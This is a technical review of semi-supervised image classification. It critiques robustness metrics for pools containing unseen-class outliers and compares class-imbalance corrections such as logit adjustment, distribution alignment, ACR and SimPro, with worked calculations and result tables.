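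RE-SSL uses two ratios instead of one. The seen ratio is the fraction of available known-class images included in the pool, and the unseen ratio is the fraction of available outliers included. On CIFAR-10, He and colleagues treat five classes as known and five as unknown, with 25,000 training images in each group. They hold the seen ratio constant and raise the unseen ratio from 0 to 1, so adding outliers enlarges the pool.

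They also ran the reverse experiment, keeping the number of outliers constant and varying the number of known-class images. FixMatch reached 41.9% accuracy with no known-class images in the pool, 54.8% with 5,000 and 60.3% with 25,000. The objection is right that the number of known-class images matters, but most of the effect comes from the first 5,000, which added 12.9 points, while the next 20,000 added 5.5. A fixed-pool test therefore probably distorts the result most near t = 1, where the known-class images run out.

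The objection is weaker against results that fall below the supervised baseline. Without unlabelled images, a method is just ordinary supervised training, so a shortage of useful ones can cancel its gain but can hardly make it worse than the baseline. Any further loss must come from the outliers or from the method's own wrong pseudo-labels. In the 2018 experiment, Mean Teacher's error was 4.3 points above the baseline's when the unlabelled pool contained only vehicles, and a lack of animals doesn't explain that increase.

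Outliers also usually reduced accuracy in RE-SSL's own results. With the known-class images held constant, 13 of 15 methods were less accurate on CIFAR-10 with all the outliers than with none. The exceptions were interpolation consistency training and UASD, which tries to filter out outliers. Neither method's accuracy changed by more than 0.3 points.

He and colleagues nonetheless stress that outliers do not always hurt. Their most striking case on CIFAR-10 is FixMatch, whose accuracy rose from 61.2% on the clean pool to 71.0% after they added 5,000 outliers from a single class. But the clean result was oddly low, slightly below the supervised baseline of 61.7% and nine points below the 70.5% that Jia and colleagues report for nearly the same task. Some of the gain may therefore be recovery from a bad starting point, but it is hard to tell because the tables that give the spread between seeds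 leave FixMatch out.

The fixed pool is still useful because, as He and colleagues concede, it resembles practice, where someone collects a certain number of images without knowing how many are outliers. RE-SSL is better for deciding whether to filter the pool, because it compares results on a pool with outliers to results on the same pool without them. The difference is how much a perfect outlier detector would help.

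### RE-SSL's scores, worked through for FixMatch

RE-SSL measures accuracy at seven unseen ratios, the six values that Jia and colleagues use for t plus 0.5. These are the FixMatch results on CIFAR-10 with 100 labels:

| Unseen ratio | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.515 | 0.514 | 0.505 | 0.442 | 0.365 |

The slope is that of the straight line that best fits the seven points. The average ratio is 0.5. Each ratio's difference from 0.5 is multiplied by the accuracy at that ratio, and the products add up to −0.156. The squared differences add up to 0.70. The slope is therefore −0.156 / 0.70 = −0.223, so the fitted line drops by 22.3 percentage points as the ratio rises from 0 to 1.

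Global magnitude is the sum of the distances between the accuracies and their average, here 0.500. The seven distances are 0.112, 0.047, 0.015, 0.014, 0.005, 0.058 and 0.135, which add up to the published value of 0.386. Unlike the slope, this score does not depend on direction, so He and colleagues can also use it where the scenarios have no natural order, for example when they change which class the outliers come from.

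The other three scores compare neighbouring points. He and colleagues divide each change in accuracy by the gap between the two ratios, which for FixMatch gives −0.325, −0.160, −0.010, −0.090, −0.315 and −0.385. Two of the scores are the worst and best of these values, −0.385 and −0.010. The third is the share of steps at which accuracy does not decrease, which for FixMatch is zero out of six.

Dividing by the gap makes these local scores sensitive to noise. The extra point at 0.5 creates two steps that are only 0.1 wide, so a random change of one percentage point counts as a slope of 0.1. CAFA, another method that tries to spot outliers, has a best adjacent change of 0.130 and a worst of −0.120, both because its result at 0.5 is a little over one point higher than its neighbours. That difference is probably due to chance, since the standard deviation between seeds is between 1.0 and 1.5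 points at all three ratios.

The problem is worse when the scale changes. In a test that varies how unevenly the outliers are spread over their classes, Fix-A-Step's accuracy drops from 68.5% to 63.8% between imbalance factors of 0.01 and 0.02. He and colleagues report this drop of less than five points as a worst adjacent change of −4.7, twelve times FixMatch's figure above.

The share of non-decreasing steps also has a weakness, since it counts ties and tiny gains the same as large gains. On ImageNet-100, OpenMatch has the highest share of any method tested, five steps out of six, but its accuracy stayed between 5.2% and 5.9% while most of the others were above 24%.

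For global robustness, He and colleagues set the lowest acceptable slope at −0.020 without explaining why. Pseudo-labelling's slope on CIFAR-10 is −0.020, exactly the threshold. The paper's definition of local robustness has its inequality reversed. It requires the worst adjacent change to be *at most* a chosen value, so a method with a steeper drop would pass more easily. They surely meant *at least*, since elsewhere in the paper they treat a larger value as better.

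### One scale for contamination

A contamination ratio of 0.2 can mean very different pools. The most useful common scale is the outliers' share of all the unlabelled images:

share = outliers / (outliers + known-class images)

Jia and colleagues already use this share, and so do Chen and colleagues when they measure hidden collapse. Chen and colleagues take their protocol from RE-SSL but do not use its ratio.

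RE-SSL's unseen ratio must be converted to get the outliers' share of the pool. If the pool contained all 25,000 known-class images, a ratio of 0.2 would add 5,000 outliers, or 5,000 / 30,000 = 16.7% of the pool. A ratio of 1.0 would add all 25,000 outliers, or 50% of the pool.

But the main experiments seem to have used far fewer known-class images. The paper doesn't give their seen ratio, but the study's code, which the GitHub user rundohe published as *Re-evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on SSL Model*, sets it to 0.2, which means 5,000 images.

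The published results agree with the code. In the reverse experiment, where the number of known-class images varies, 14 of the 15 methods have accuracies at a seen ratio of 0.2 that are within 0.2 points of their main results at an unseen ratio of 0.2. The match is much worse at a seen ratio of 1.0, where FixMatch, for example, is 5.6 points higher than in the main results.

With 5,000 known-class images, the shares are much larger:

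| Ratio as published | RE-SSL with 25,000 known-class images | RE-SSL with 5,000, as apparently run | Jia and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.4 | 28.6% | 66.7% | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 33.3% | 71.4% | – | 50% |
| 0.6 | 37.5% | 75.0% | 60% | – |
| 0.8 | 44.4% | 80.0% | 80% | – |
| 1.0 | 50.0% | 83.3% | 100% | – |

RE-SSL's mildest contamination is as heavy as the heaviest that Chen and colleagues tested. Six of its seven points have at least as many outliers as known-class images, so its scores mostly reflect performance on heavily contaminated pools and show little about performance on a pool with 10% or 20% outliers.

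The choice of scale also changes the slopes, even though the accuracies stay the same. On RE-SSL's own scale, FixMatch's first step (−0.325) is nearly as steep as its last (−0.385). If the scale is instead the outliers' share of the pool, the first step covers half of the scale and has a slope of −0.13, while the last covers 3.3 percentage points and has a slope of −2.31.

Because there are few known-class images, RE-SSL also does not hold everything else constant. If each batch is a random draw from the pool, known-class images fill every unlabelled place at a ratio of 0 but only one in six at a ratio of 1.0. Unless training lasts longer, part of the performance drop that RE-SSL attributes to outliers may come from slower learning.

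### Published values that don't follow the formulas

RE-SSL defines global magnitude as an integral from 0 to 1, which would be about 0.05 for FixMatch. The published value of 0.386 is instead a sum over the seven ratios at which accuracy was measured, so measuring at 14 ratios would roughly double it even if the accuracy curve stayed the same.

This matters because He and colleagues compare global magnitudes across tests with different numbers of points. They vary the number of outliers at seven levels, but they use only five for each of the other factors: how many classes the outliers come from, which class they come from and how unevenly they are spread. Averaged over 14 methods, the global magnitudes look like this:

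| What varies among the outliers | Points | Published sum | Average distance per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of images | 7 | 0.170 | 0.024 |
| Number of classes | 5 | 0.097 | 0.019 |
| Which class | 5 | 0.081 | 0.016 |
| Balance between classes | 5 | 0.040 | 0.008 |

He and colleagues conclude that the methods are most sensitive to the number of outlier images. Averaging per point keeps this order but shrinks the lead over the number of classes from 75% to about 25%. The order can change for individual methods. Pseudo-labelling has a higher sum for the number of images (0.038, against 0.036 for the number of classes) but a lower average per point (0.005 against 0.007). Even with averages, the comparison isn't quite fair, because only the seven-point test, which varies the number of images, includes the clean pool.

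He and colleagues also mix up columns in the text of the paper. They praise FlexMatch and VAT for high best adjacent changes on CIFAR-10, 0.166 and 0.111, but these are global magnitudes, for which lower is better. The two methods' best adjacent changes are 0.020 and 0.000. In a slide presentation, they repeat that FlexMatch is among the most stable methods locally, but its worst adjacent change on CIFAR-10, −0.265, is the fourth-steepest drop among the ten ordinary methods.

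The 2024 benchmark has a similar problem with its expected variation magnitude. By the formula, this is the total distance the curve travels, so it can't be smaller than the drop from the curve's starting point to its lowest point. In the outlier test on CIFAR-10, FreeMatch starts at 0.815 and has a low of 0.640, a drop of 0.175, but its published variation is 0.035, exactly a fifth of that. FixMatch drops by at least 0.226, and its published variation is 0.047.

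Jia and colleagues evidently reported the average change per 0.2 step of t, taken over the five steps between the six points. This doesn't affect comparisons within the benchmark, because every curve has the same five steps. But the printed formula gives values five times larger, so anyone who applies it to a new method can't compare the result directly with the published ones.

The published values of variation stability also seem to be on a different scale from its formula. UASD's value in the same test is 0.002, but its five changes are so small that the formula could give at most about 0.0008. The published value makes more sense as the standard deviation of the changes between neighbouring points. Jia and colleagues remark that variation magnitude and variation stability agree closely despite their different definitions. Some of that agreement probably follows from the definitions, since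 both measures summarise the same five changes and must be small when the changes are small.

### When a flat curve means nothing

Neither benchmark includes the supervised baseline in its definition of robustness, but work on "safe" semi-supervised learning defines safety relative to it. *Rethinking Safe Semi-supervised Learning* (Ma, 2023) explains that "safe" means a model trained with extra unlabelled data is no worse than a simple supervised one.

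Without that condition, a method can get an excellent robustness score by ignoring the pool. UASD averages the network's predictions from earlier in training and uses only images for which the average is confident. In the CIFAR-10 outlier test of Jia and colleagues, its accuracy is 64.1% on the clean pool, 64.4% on average and 64.1% at worst. The smallest σ_E is 0.003 and the smallest σ_W is zero, which is almost perfect. The supervised baseline's accuracy is 64.3%.

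MTCF's accuracy falls from 79.8% on the clean pool to 68.1% at worst, and averages 74.7%. Its σ_E is 0.051 and its σ_W is 0.117, so by these measures it is far less robust than UASD. But its worst accuracy is 3.7 points higher than UASD's average, so MTCF is the better choice whatever the share of outliers.

The definition can even favour a method with very low accuracy. In the CIFAR-100 test that replaces colour images in the pool with greyscale ones, MTCF started at 17.0% accuracy with the clean pool, less than half the 36.8% of the supervised baseline, which was trained without the pool. MTCF's accuracy never fell below 17.0% as the share of greyscale images grew, so its σ_W is zero, which counts as perfect worst-case robustness.

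RE-SSL's slope has the same problem, since a method can fail with high accuracy or pass with low accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a cut-off of −0.020, He and colleagues count pseudo-labelling, interpolation consistency training, UASD and CAFA as relatively robust. MTCF fails with a slope of −0.070, although it is the most accurate method at every ratio. Its lowest accuracy is 69.2%, and the highest accuracy of any of those four is 67.7%, for pseudo-labelling on the clean pool. On CIFAR-100, MTCF passes with a slope of −0.018, but its accuracy is between 22.0% and 24.8%, about half the 42.2% of the supervised baseline, which uses no unlabelled data.

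Consistent with this reading, He and colleagues attribute the stability of pseudo-labelling and the Π-Model to the very small loss that these methods compute on unlabelled images. A loss this small has little influence on the network's weights, whether the images are outliers that could do harm or known-class images that could help.

A score that leaves out the clean pool can also make a collapsed method look stable. He and colleagues compared outliers from CIFAR-10 itself with handwritten digits from MNIST, changing which class or digit the outliers came from. VAT's global magnitude, which measures only how much accuracy varies with that choice, was 0.084 with the CIFAR-10 classes and 0.032 with the digits. He and colleagues conclude that methods are more robust to the choice of class when the outliers are far from the known ones. The choice of digit did hardly matter, but VAT collapsed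 by about the same amount with every digit. Its accuracy was between 56.4% and 58.1%, compared with 71.0% on the clean pool and 61.7% for the supervised baseline.

### Which scores to report together

A useful report needs the supervised baseline, the accuracy on the clean pool, the average accuracy and the worst accuracy. The difference between the worst accuracy and the baseline shows whether the method ever does harm, and the difference between the clean accuracy and the baseline shows whether it has anything to lose. Here are some of the methods from the CIFAR-10 outlier test of Jia and colleagues, with accuracies in percent and differences in points:

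| Method | Clean pool | Average | Worst | Worst minus baseline | Drop from clean pool to worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 64.3 | 64.3 | 64.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| UASD | 64.1 | 64.4 | 64.1 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| MTCF | 79.8 | 74.7 | 68.1 | +3.8 | 11.7 |
| FreeMatch | 81.5 | 73.3 | 64.0 | −0.3 | 17.5 |
| FixMatch | 70.5 | 60.8 | 47.9 | −16.4 | 22.6 |

The drop in the last column is the worst-case robustness score, and UASD ranks first on it. MTCF ranks first by margin over the baseline, where UASD and FreeMatch are about level with each other. Only FixMatch clearly collapses. UASD and FreeMatch both match the baseline at their worst, but FreeMatch is nine points better than UASD on average.

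The small margins are hard to interpret without the spread between seeds. Jia and colleagues average over three seeds but don't report the spread. In RE-SSL, which has a similar set-up and also uses three seeds, the standard deviation on CIFAR-10 is usually between one and two points, and much higher for some methods. A margin of −0.2 or −0.3 is therefore no evidence of harm.

Every reported accuracy should come with the outliers' share of the pool and the number of known-class images. When the whole accuracy curve is shown, the slope and the global magnitude add little. They may help to sort a long list of methods, but only among those whose accuracy is above the baseline.

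The choice of pools in a benchmark also affects the average accuracy and may change which method ranks best. Across RE-SSL's seven ratios on CIFAR-10, MixMatch averages 70.4% and FreeMatch only 63.4%, because FreeMatch loses so much accuracy in the pools with the most outliers. Over just the clean pool and the pool with 50% outliers, FreeMatch averages about 74% and MixMatch 72%. Jia and colleagues' expected accuracy accounts for this by weighting each level of mismatch by its probability, P(t), but they treat every level as equally likely when they compare average robustness. Someone who has labelled a random sample of 200 images from the pool and found 20 outliers knows that the share is probably between 6% and 15%, and should give most of the weight to results in that range.

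## When class frequencies differ: distribution alignment and ACR

An unlabelled pool can mislead a classifier even if every image in it belongs to a known class. The problem often starts with an imbalanced labelled set and gets worse if the pool has a different mix of classes. The usual remedy is to correct the network's predictions for class frequencies, which works well when the method has the right frequencies for the pool but can do harm otherwise.

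### How imbalanced labels bias pseudo-labels

Suppose a labelled set of wildlife photographs is 99% deer and 1% lynx. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a new photograph shows a deer are the product of two ratios:

P(deer | image) / P(lynx | image) = [P(image | deer) / P(image | lynx)] × [P(deer) / P(lynx)]

The first ratio on the right measures the evidence in the image. The second depends only on how common the classes are, and here it is 99. If a blurred photograph fits a deer and a lynx equally well, its evidence ratio is 1, so the odds are 99 to 1 for deer, and a network that has learned the labelled set well gives "deer" a probability of 99%.

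That is enough to pass FixMatch's threshold of 0.95. The photograph would pass as a deer even if it fitted a lynx five times better than a deer, because the odds would still be almost 20 to 1 in favor of deer. To pass as a lynx, it would have to fit a lynx about 1,900 times better than a deer.

If the pool is also 99% deer, these pseudo-labels are fine, since 99 of 100 such photographs show deer. In a balanced pool, half of these photographs would show lynxes, but FixMatch would still train on all of them as deer. Its feedback loop would then make the network even more likely to predict "deer".

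The correction is easiest to see in the network's raw scores, or logits. The gap between two logits is the natural logarithm of the odds, so Bayes' rule turns into a sum:

logit gap = ln(evidence ratio) + ln 99

Subtracting ln 99, about 4.6, from the gap leaves only the evidence, and the blurred photograph gets 50% for each animal. With any number of classes, the rule is

adjusted logit of class y = logit of class y − ln π(y)

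where π(y) is the share of class y in the labelled set. For lynxes, ln 0.01 is −4.6, so the rule raises the lynx logit by 4.6 and barely touches the deer logit.

*Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana et al., 2020) shows that this adjustment gives the classifier with the lowest possible balanced error, which is the average of the error rates of each class. A program that always answers "deer" gets only 1% of these photographs wrong, but its balanced error is 50%.

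Logit adjustment can also happen during training, with the loss function adding ln π(y) to each logit before it computes the softmax. The added term accounts for the advantage of common classes, so the logits only have to represent the evidence, and the classifier uses them unadjusted at test time. Menon and colleagues contrast this with the older method of giving rare classes more weight in the loss. Weighting does little for a network that can fit every labelled image perfectly, because a perfect fit stays optimal whatever the weights.

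In practice, researchers subtract τ × ln π(y) and tune the strength τ. In theory, τ should be 1, but only if the network's probabilities are accurate. A network whose logits are twice as large as they should be has a bias of 9.2 instead of 4.6, and needs τ = 2. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that label counts may be a poor guide to the bias a network has learned, and estimates that bias from the network's own predictions.

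### The right correction depends on the pool

All this assumes that only the class frequencies change. Fan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Theory-inspired Label Shift Adaptation via Aligned Distribution Mixture*, give the example of migratory birds, whose numbers in one place differ between spring and winter while each species looks the same. If deer in the pool also look different, perhaps because the cameras work at night, adjusting the frequencies is not enough.

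For a pool with class shares ρ(y), the correction removes the old frequencies and puts in the new ones. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) uses this general form:

adjusted logit of class y = logit of class y − ln π(y) + ln ρ(y)

For the blurred photograph, this gives three quite different answers:

| Pool | Amount to subtract from the deer–lynx gap | Probability of deer |
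|---|---|---|
| 99% deer, like the labels | 0 | 99% |
| Balanced | ln 99 ≈ 4.6 | 50% |
| Reversed, 1% deer | 2 × ln 99 ≈ 9.2 | 1% |

These corrections correspond to τ = 0, 1 and 2. The difficulty is that nobody knows ρ.

Counting the network's predictions gives a distorted estimate of the class frequencies in the unlabelled pool, because the network makes mistakes. Fan and colleagues review methods that correct the estimate with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the network confuses each pair of classes. Suppose the pool contains only deer and lynxes, and a classifier calls 90% of the deer, 20% of the lynxes and 55% of the whole pool "deer". If d is the true share of deer, then 0.9d + 0.2(1 − d) = 0.55, so d is 50%. The 90% and the 20% have to come from labelled images, and with only five labelled lynxes, the 20% is little better than a guess.

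### Distribution alignment and wrong targets

Distribution alignment chooses a target mix and rescales predictions so that on average they match it:

aligned probability of y ∝ predicted probability of y × (target share of y / average predicted share of y)

The average is taken over the network's recent predictions for the pool. Since multiplying probabilities by a factor is the same as adding its logarithm to the logits, distribution alignment is logit adjustment with the network's average predictions in place of the label counts. Guo and colleagues call alignment the general principle behind methods for imbalanced pools. CoMatch uses it with equal class frequencies as the target.

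Suppose a pool is balanced but the network's predictions average 80% deer and 20% lynx. An even target multiplies deer probabilities by 0.5 / 0.8 and lynx probabilities by 0.5 / 0.2, which shifts the odds towards lynx by a factor of four. A photograph predicted to be 70% deer becomes 63% lynx. This correction is reasonable because the network was labelling too many lynxes as deer.

Now suppose the pool really is 80% deer and the network is right. The calculation is the same, so the photograph's lynx probability still becomes 63%, although 70% of such photographs show deer. An original lynx probability of 83% is enough to pass the 0.95 threshold, and about 17% of the photographs at that level are deer. The threshold therefore no longer limits wrong labels to 5%.

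Wei and Gan measured the damage from aligning to the wrong class mix on CIFAR-10-LT, a "long-tailed" version of CIFAR-10 in which class sizes fall steadily from the most common class to the rarest. The labelled set had an imbalance ratio of 100, meaning its largest class was 100 times the size of its smallest, and the unlabelled pool had the reverse mix. CReST, a method that builds on FixMatch and favours rare classes when it selects pseudo-labels, reached 70.7% accuracy. CReST+, which adds alignment to the labelled mix, reached only 62.9%, losing nearly all of CReST's gain over FixMatch, which reached 62.5%. On a balanced pool, where the labelled mix is closer to the true one, alignment lowered accuracy by only one point.

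The effect is less clear on CIFAR-100-LT with a ratio of 10 and a reversed pool. CReST+ got 39.1%, well below FixMatch's 44.2%, but CReST without alignment did no better, at 39.0%. DARP, another method that aligns pseudo-labels to the labelled mix, got 36.9%. Yet DARP beat FixMatch by 7.6 points on the reversed CIFAR-10-LT pool. Perhaps FixMatch's pseudo-labels there were even more skewed than the labelled set, so aligning them to the labelled mix still moved them closer to the pool's true mix.

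An even target has the same weakness. *Beyond Distribution Estimation* (Hou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports results from training with 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images, four per class. On a balanced unlabelled pool, FreeMatch, which pushes its predictions towards an even class mix, reached 69.9% accuracy and FixMatch reached 58.8%. When some classes in the pool were up to 150 times as common as others, with class frequencies in arbitrary order, FreeMatch fell to 45.4% and FixMatch to 48.4%. The pools were the same size, so the drops come from the class mix.

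### How ACR chooses its correction

ACR estimates which kind of pool it has and sets the strength of the correction accordingly. Wei and Gan observed that pseudo-labels that lean towards rare classes help to train a balanced classifier, but the feature extractor learns best from pseudo-labels that match the true class mix of the pool. ACR therefore has one shared feature extractor and two classifiers, the standard branch and the balanced branch. The standard branch is essentially FixMatch.

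A training step goes as follows:

1. Both branches train on the labelled images. The standard branch uses ordinary cross-entropy, and the balanced branch uses the logit-adjusted loss with τ = 2.
2. The standard branch computes logits for the weakly augmented copy of each unlabelled image.
3. ACR subtracts τ × ln π(y) from these logits with a fixed τ. The highest result is the pseudo-label for the balanced branch, and it leans towards rare classes.
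4. ACR makes a separate pseudo-label for the standard branch in the same way, but with a τ that changes during training.
5. Each branch learns to predict its pseudo-label from the strongly augmented copy. An image counts if either the adjusted logits or the branch's own logits give a confidence of at least 0.95, which lets in more images of rare classes.

The total loss is the unweighted sum of four terms, one labelled and one unlabelled for each branch. As in FixMatch, the unlabelled pool also includes the labelled images without their labels.

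To set the changing τ, ACR keeps a running average of the balanced branch's predictions for the pool, after a few warm-up iterations. It compares this estimated mix with three preset mixes, which Wei and Gan call anchor distributions. The consistent anchor is the labelled mix, the uniform anchor gives every class the same share, and the reversed anchor turns the labelled mix upside down. The distance between two mixes p and q is the Kullback–Leibler divergence averaged over both directions, which simplifies to

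distance = ½ × Σ (p(y) − q(y)) × ln(p(y) / q(y))

and is zero when the mixes are identical. The strength is then

τ = 2 × exp(d_con) / (exp(d_con) + exp(d_uni) + exp(d_rev))

where the three d's are the distances to the consistent, uniform and reversed anchors. A pool far from the labelled mix has a large d_con, which pushes τ towards 2. A pool with the labelled mix has a large d_rev, which pushes τ towards 0.

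Even with a perfect estimate of the pool, the formula only approximates the theoretical corrections:

| Pool | Theoretical τ | ACR's τ, 10 classes, ratio 100 | ACR's τ, 100 classes, ratio 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as the labels | 0 | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| Balanced | 1 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Reversed | 2 | 1.76 | 1.01 |

At a ratio of 100 the formula works well. At a ratio of 10 the three anchors are so close together that τ hardly changes, and a reversed pool gets only about half the theoretical correction.

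### ACR against FixMatch

When ACR came out in 2023, it beat FixMatch and every other method in Wei and Gan's comparison by a wide margin. In the CIFAR-10-LT test below, the commonest class has 500 labelled images and the rarest has 5. In the CIFAR-100-LT test, the numbers are 50 and 5. The test images are balanced, and the figures are accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and labelled imbalance | Pool | Supervised baseline | FixMatch | ACR |
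|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-LT, ratio 100 | Same mix | 47.3 | 67.8 | 81.6 |
| | Balanced | 47.3 | 73.0 | 92.1 |
| | Reversed | 47.3 | 62.5 | 85.0 |
| CIFAR-100-LT, ratio 10 | Same mix | 29.6 | 45.2 | 55.7 |
| | Balanced | 29.6 | 45.5 | 66.0 |
| | Reversed | 29.6 | 44.2 | 57.0 |

On CIFAR-10-LT, the gap between the best and the worst pool is 10.5 points for both methods, though ACR is 14 to 23 points more accurate. Part of each gap comes from pool size rather than class frequencies, because the balanced pool has 40,000 images and the other two have about 9,900 each.

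ACR also did well on real imbalance. ImageNet-127 groups the thousand classes of ImageNet into 127, with an imbalance ratio of about 286. On 32 × 32 pixel images, FixMatch reached 29.7% and ACR 57.2%, although the test set was as imbalanced as the training data.

Wei and Gan then removed parts of ACR one at a time. With τ for the standard branch fixed at 2, accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT fell from 81.6% to 76.8% when the pool had the same class mix as the labelled data, but changed by at most 0.3 points on the other two pools. Adapting τ therefore mainly keeps ACR from correcting a pool that needs no correction. Leaving the labelled images out of the pool lowered accuracy by five points on the reversed pool and by almost nothing on the others. The reversed pool has only 40 images of the class with 500 labelled images, so the labelled images probably make up much of what the network sees of that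 class.

FixMatch stayed above the supervised baseline in all these tests, so the imbalance reduced its gain without making it collapse. That result seems to depend on the make-up of each batch. Du, Han and Huang (2024) note in *SimPro* that the experiments used two unlabelled images for each labelled one. When they raised the number to eight, close to the seven used in the original FixMatch, its accuracy on CIFAR-10-LT with a ratio of 150 fell from 62.9% to 40.7% on an unlabelled pool with the same class mix as the labelled data. On a pool dominated by medium-sized classes, it fell from 64.3% to 27.1%. Both results are below Wei and Gan's supervised baseline of 44.2% for the same labelled data, so FixMatch did collapse. Adding unlabelled images to each batch increases the number of biased pseudo-labels per real label. A version of ACR without anchors also lost accuracy, falling from 83.2%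 to 58.9% on the reversed pool.

### Pools that ACR cannot describe

Subtracting τ × ln π(y) is the right correction only for a pool whose class shares are proportional to π(y) raised to the power 1 − τ. This covers the labelled mix, the balanced mix, the reversed mix and everything in between. In such pools, the classes have the same order of size as in the labelled set, or exactly the opposite order. Wei and Gan also varied the pool's imbalance ratio in steps between the labelled mix and the reversed one. ACR beat DASO throughout, but all of those pools have class shares of this form.

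Du and colleagues tested two pools that match none of ACR's anchors. In the "middle" pool, the most common classes are those of medium size in the labelled set. In the "head-tail" pool, the most common and the least common labelled classes both dominate. The middle pool is about as far from the consistent anchor as from the reversed one, so ACR's formula gives a τ a little below 1 and treats the pool as roughly balanced. ACR's advantage is smaller when the pool matches no anchor, but ACR still reached 77.9% on the middle pool and 79.0% on the head-tail pool, compared with 64.3% and 58.3% for FixMatch.

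Balanced labels are a worse case for ACR. If a project has 50 labelled photographs of every species and a pool full of deer, the consistent, uniform and reversed anchors are identical. ln π(y) is also the same for every class, so subtracting any multiple of it changes no prediction. ACR then can't correct for the pool's class mix and is little more than FixMatch with an extra classifier. The test with 40 labels, four per class, is consistent with this. ACR averaged 52.1% over nine pools and FixMatch 53.2%.

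ACR cannot reject outliers, and they also distort its estimate of the class mix. Suppose a CIFAR-10-LT pool contains CIFAR images in the labelled mix and an equal number of house-number digits, all of which the balanced branch assigns to the rarest class. That class would then make up about half of the estimated mix, and τ would rise from 0.08 to about 0.73, nearly the value for a balanced pool. ACR would push the pseudo-labels of the CIFAR images towards rare classes, even though those images already have the labelled mix.

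The closest test of this is on STL-10, whose 100,000 unlabelled images include animals and vehicles from outside the ten labelled classes. With a labelled imbalance ratio of 20 and 150 labelled images in the most common class, FixMatch reached 47.6% accuracy and ACR reached 75.1%. ACR can therefore still work well with some near outliers in the pool, but the experiment had no clean pool for comparison.

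### Estimating the mix without anchors

SimPro, the method of Du and colleagues, drops the anchors and estimates the share of every class. It uses expectation-maximisation, a general technique that alternates between guessing missing data and refitting a model to the guesses. Here the missing data are the labels of the pool. SimPro starts from an even mix and repeats two steps:

1. It adds the logarithm of the estimated class shares of the pool to the logits and computes pseudo-labels from the result.
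2. It averages the confident pseudo-labels to update the estimated shares. It also trains the network with a logit-adjusted loss, using the combined class frequencies of the labelled images and the pseudo-labels.

The logits themselves learn only the evidence, and the class frequencies stay in a separate list that SimPro can update directly.

*Three Heads Are Better Than One* (Ma, Elezi and colleagues, 2023) introduces ComPlementary Experts (CPE), which considers only three kinds of pool but doesn't have to decide between them. It trains three classifiers on shared features, each with a different τ, because Ma and colleagues had found that no single τ suits every pool. They measured pseudo-labels by their F1 score, which is high when the labels are mostly right and cover most of the class. On a reversed pool, raising τ from 0 to 4 raised the F1 score for the classes most common in the labelled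 data from 0.41 to 0.77. On a pool with the same class mix as the labelled data, it lowered the score for the rarest classes from 0.65 to 0.27. CPE uses the middle, balanced classifier for the final predictions.

Du and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10-LT with a labelled ratio of 150 (accuracies in percent):

| Method | Same mix | Balanced | Reversed | Middle | Head-tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
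| FixMatch | 62.9 | 67.6 | 59.9 | 64.3 | 58.3 |
| ACR | 77.0 | 91.3 | 81.8 | 77.9 | 79.0 |
| CPE | 76.8 | 81.0 | 80.8 | – | – |
| SimPro | 74.2 | 93.6 | 83.5 | 82.6 | 81.0 |
| SimPro with anchors | 80.0 | 94.1 | 85.0 | – | – |

As expected, SimPro's lead over ACR is largest on the middle pool, at 4.7 points. ACR is more accurate when the pool has the same class mix as the labelled data. Adding the three anchors to SimPro raises its accuracy on all three pools that match an anchor, so knowing the likely mixes in advance still helps.

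Each method does best with its own ratio of unlabelled to labelled images in a batch, so SimPro's advantage also depends on using its ratio of eight to one. With the older, smaller share of unlabelled images, its accuracy dropped to 52.7% on the pool whose class mix matches the labelled data and 58.8% on the middle pool. ACR without its anchors reached 70.9% and 73.8% in the same tests.

For two classes, Du and colleagues prove a bound that suggests why small mistakes in the estimate can matter. The extra error from a wrong estimate is at most the size of the mistake divided by 2 × (share of the common class) × (share of the rare class). With shares of 99% and 1%, the bound for a mistake of one percentage point is about 50 points of extra error. The actual increase is surely much smaller, but the bound grows quickly as the rare class gets rarer.

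Both methods did much worse in later comparisons. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It on a Leash*, reran them on CIFAR-10-LT with a ratio of 100 and slightly different numbers of images. On the reversed pool, ACR without anchors reached 62.5% and SimPro 63.7%, whereas Du and colleagues had reported 85.2% and 85.8%. FixMatch's accuracy fell much less, from 62.5% to 57.6%. On CIFAR-100-LT, averaged over nine combinations of pool and ratio, FixMatch reached 44.2%, SimPro 39.9% and ACR without anchors 36.9%.

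The large difference between the results is hard to explain. Hou, Han and colleagues keep labelled images out of the pool. Wei and Gan found that this lowered ACR's accuracy by five points on the reversed pool, but that leaves most of the 23-point gap unexplained. Less careful tuning of the older methods may explain some of the rest. The ranking of ACR and SimPro is therefore uncertain, as is the size of their lead over FixMatch.

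Hou, Han and colleagues propose controllable pseudo-label generation (CPG), which accepts a pseudo-label only if the weak and strong copies of an image get the same label and both pass the threshold. CPG moves the accepted images into the labelled set, counts the classes there and uses the counts for logit adjustment, so it doesn't need to estimate the pool's class frequencies in advance. It reached 82.4% on the reversed pool above and averaged 47.3% on CIFAR-100-LT, three points more than FixMatch.

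### Giving up the estimate

With very few labels, estimates of the class mix can fail completely. Hou, Ma and colleagues tested this with 40 labelled CIFAR-10 images and pools of 11,650 images. The skewed pools have an imbalance ratio of 150. In the long-tailed pool the class sizes fall in a fixed order, and in the arbitrary pool the order is random. These are accuracies in percent, averaged over three seeds:

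| Method | Balanced pool | Long-tailed pool | Arbitrary pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| FixMatch | 58.8 | 45.3 | 48.4 |
| ACR | 57.5 | 43.4 | 45.1 |
| SimPro | 15.9 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| CPG | 62.2 | 49.1 | 50.2 |
| SAGE | 77.0 | 59.3 | 61.2 |

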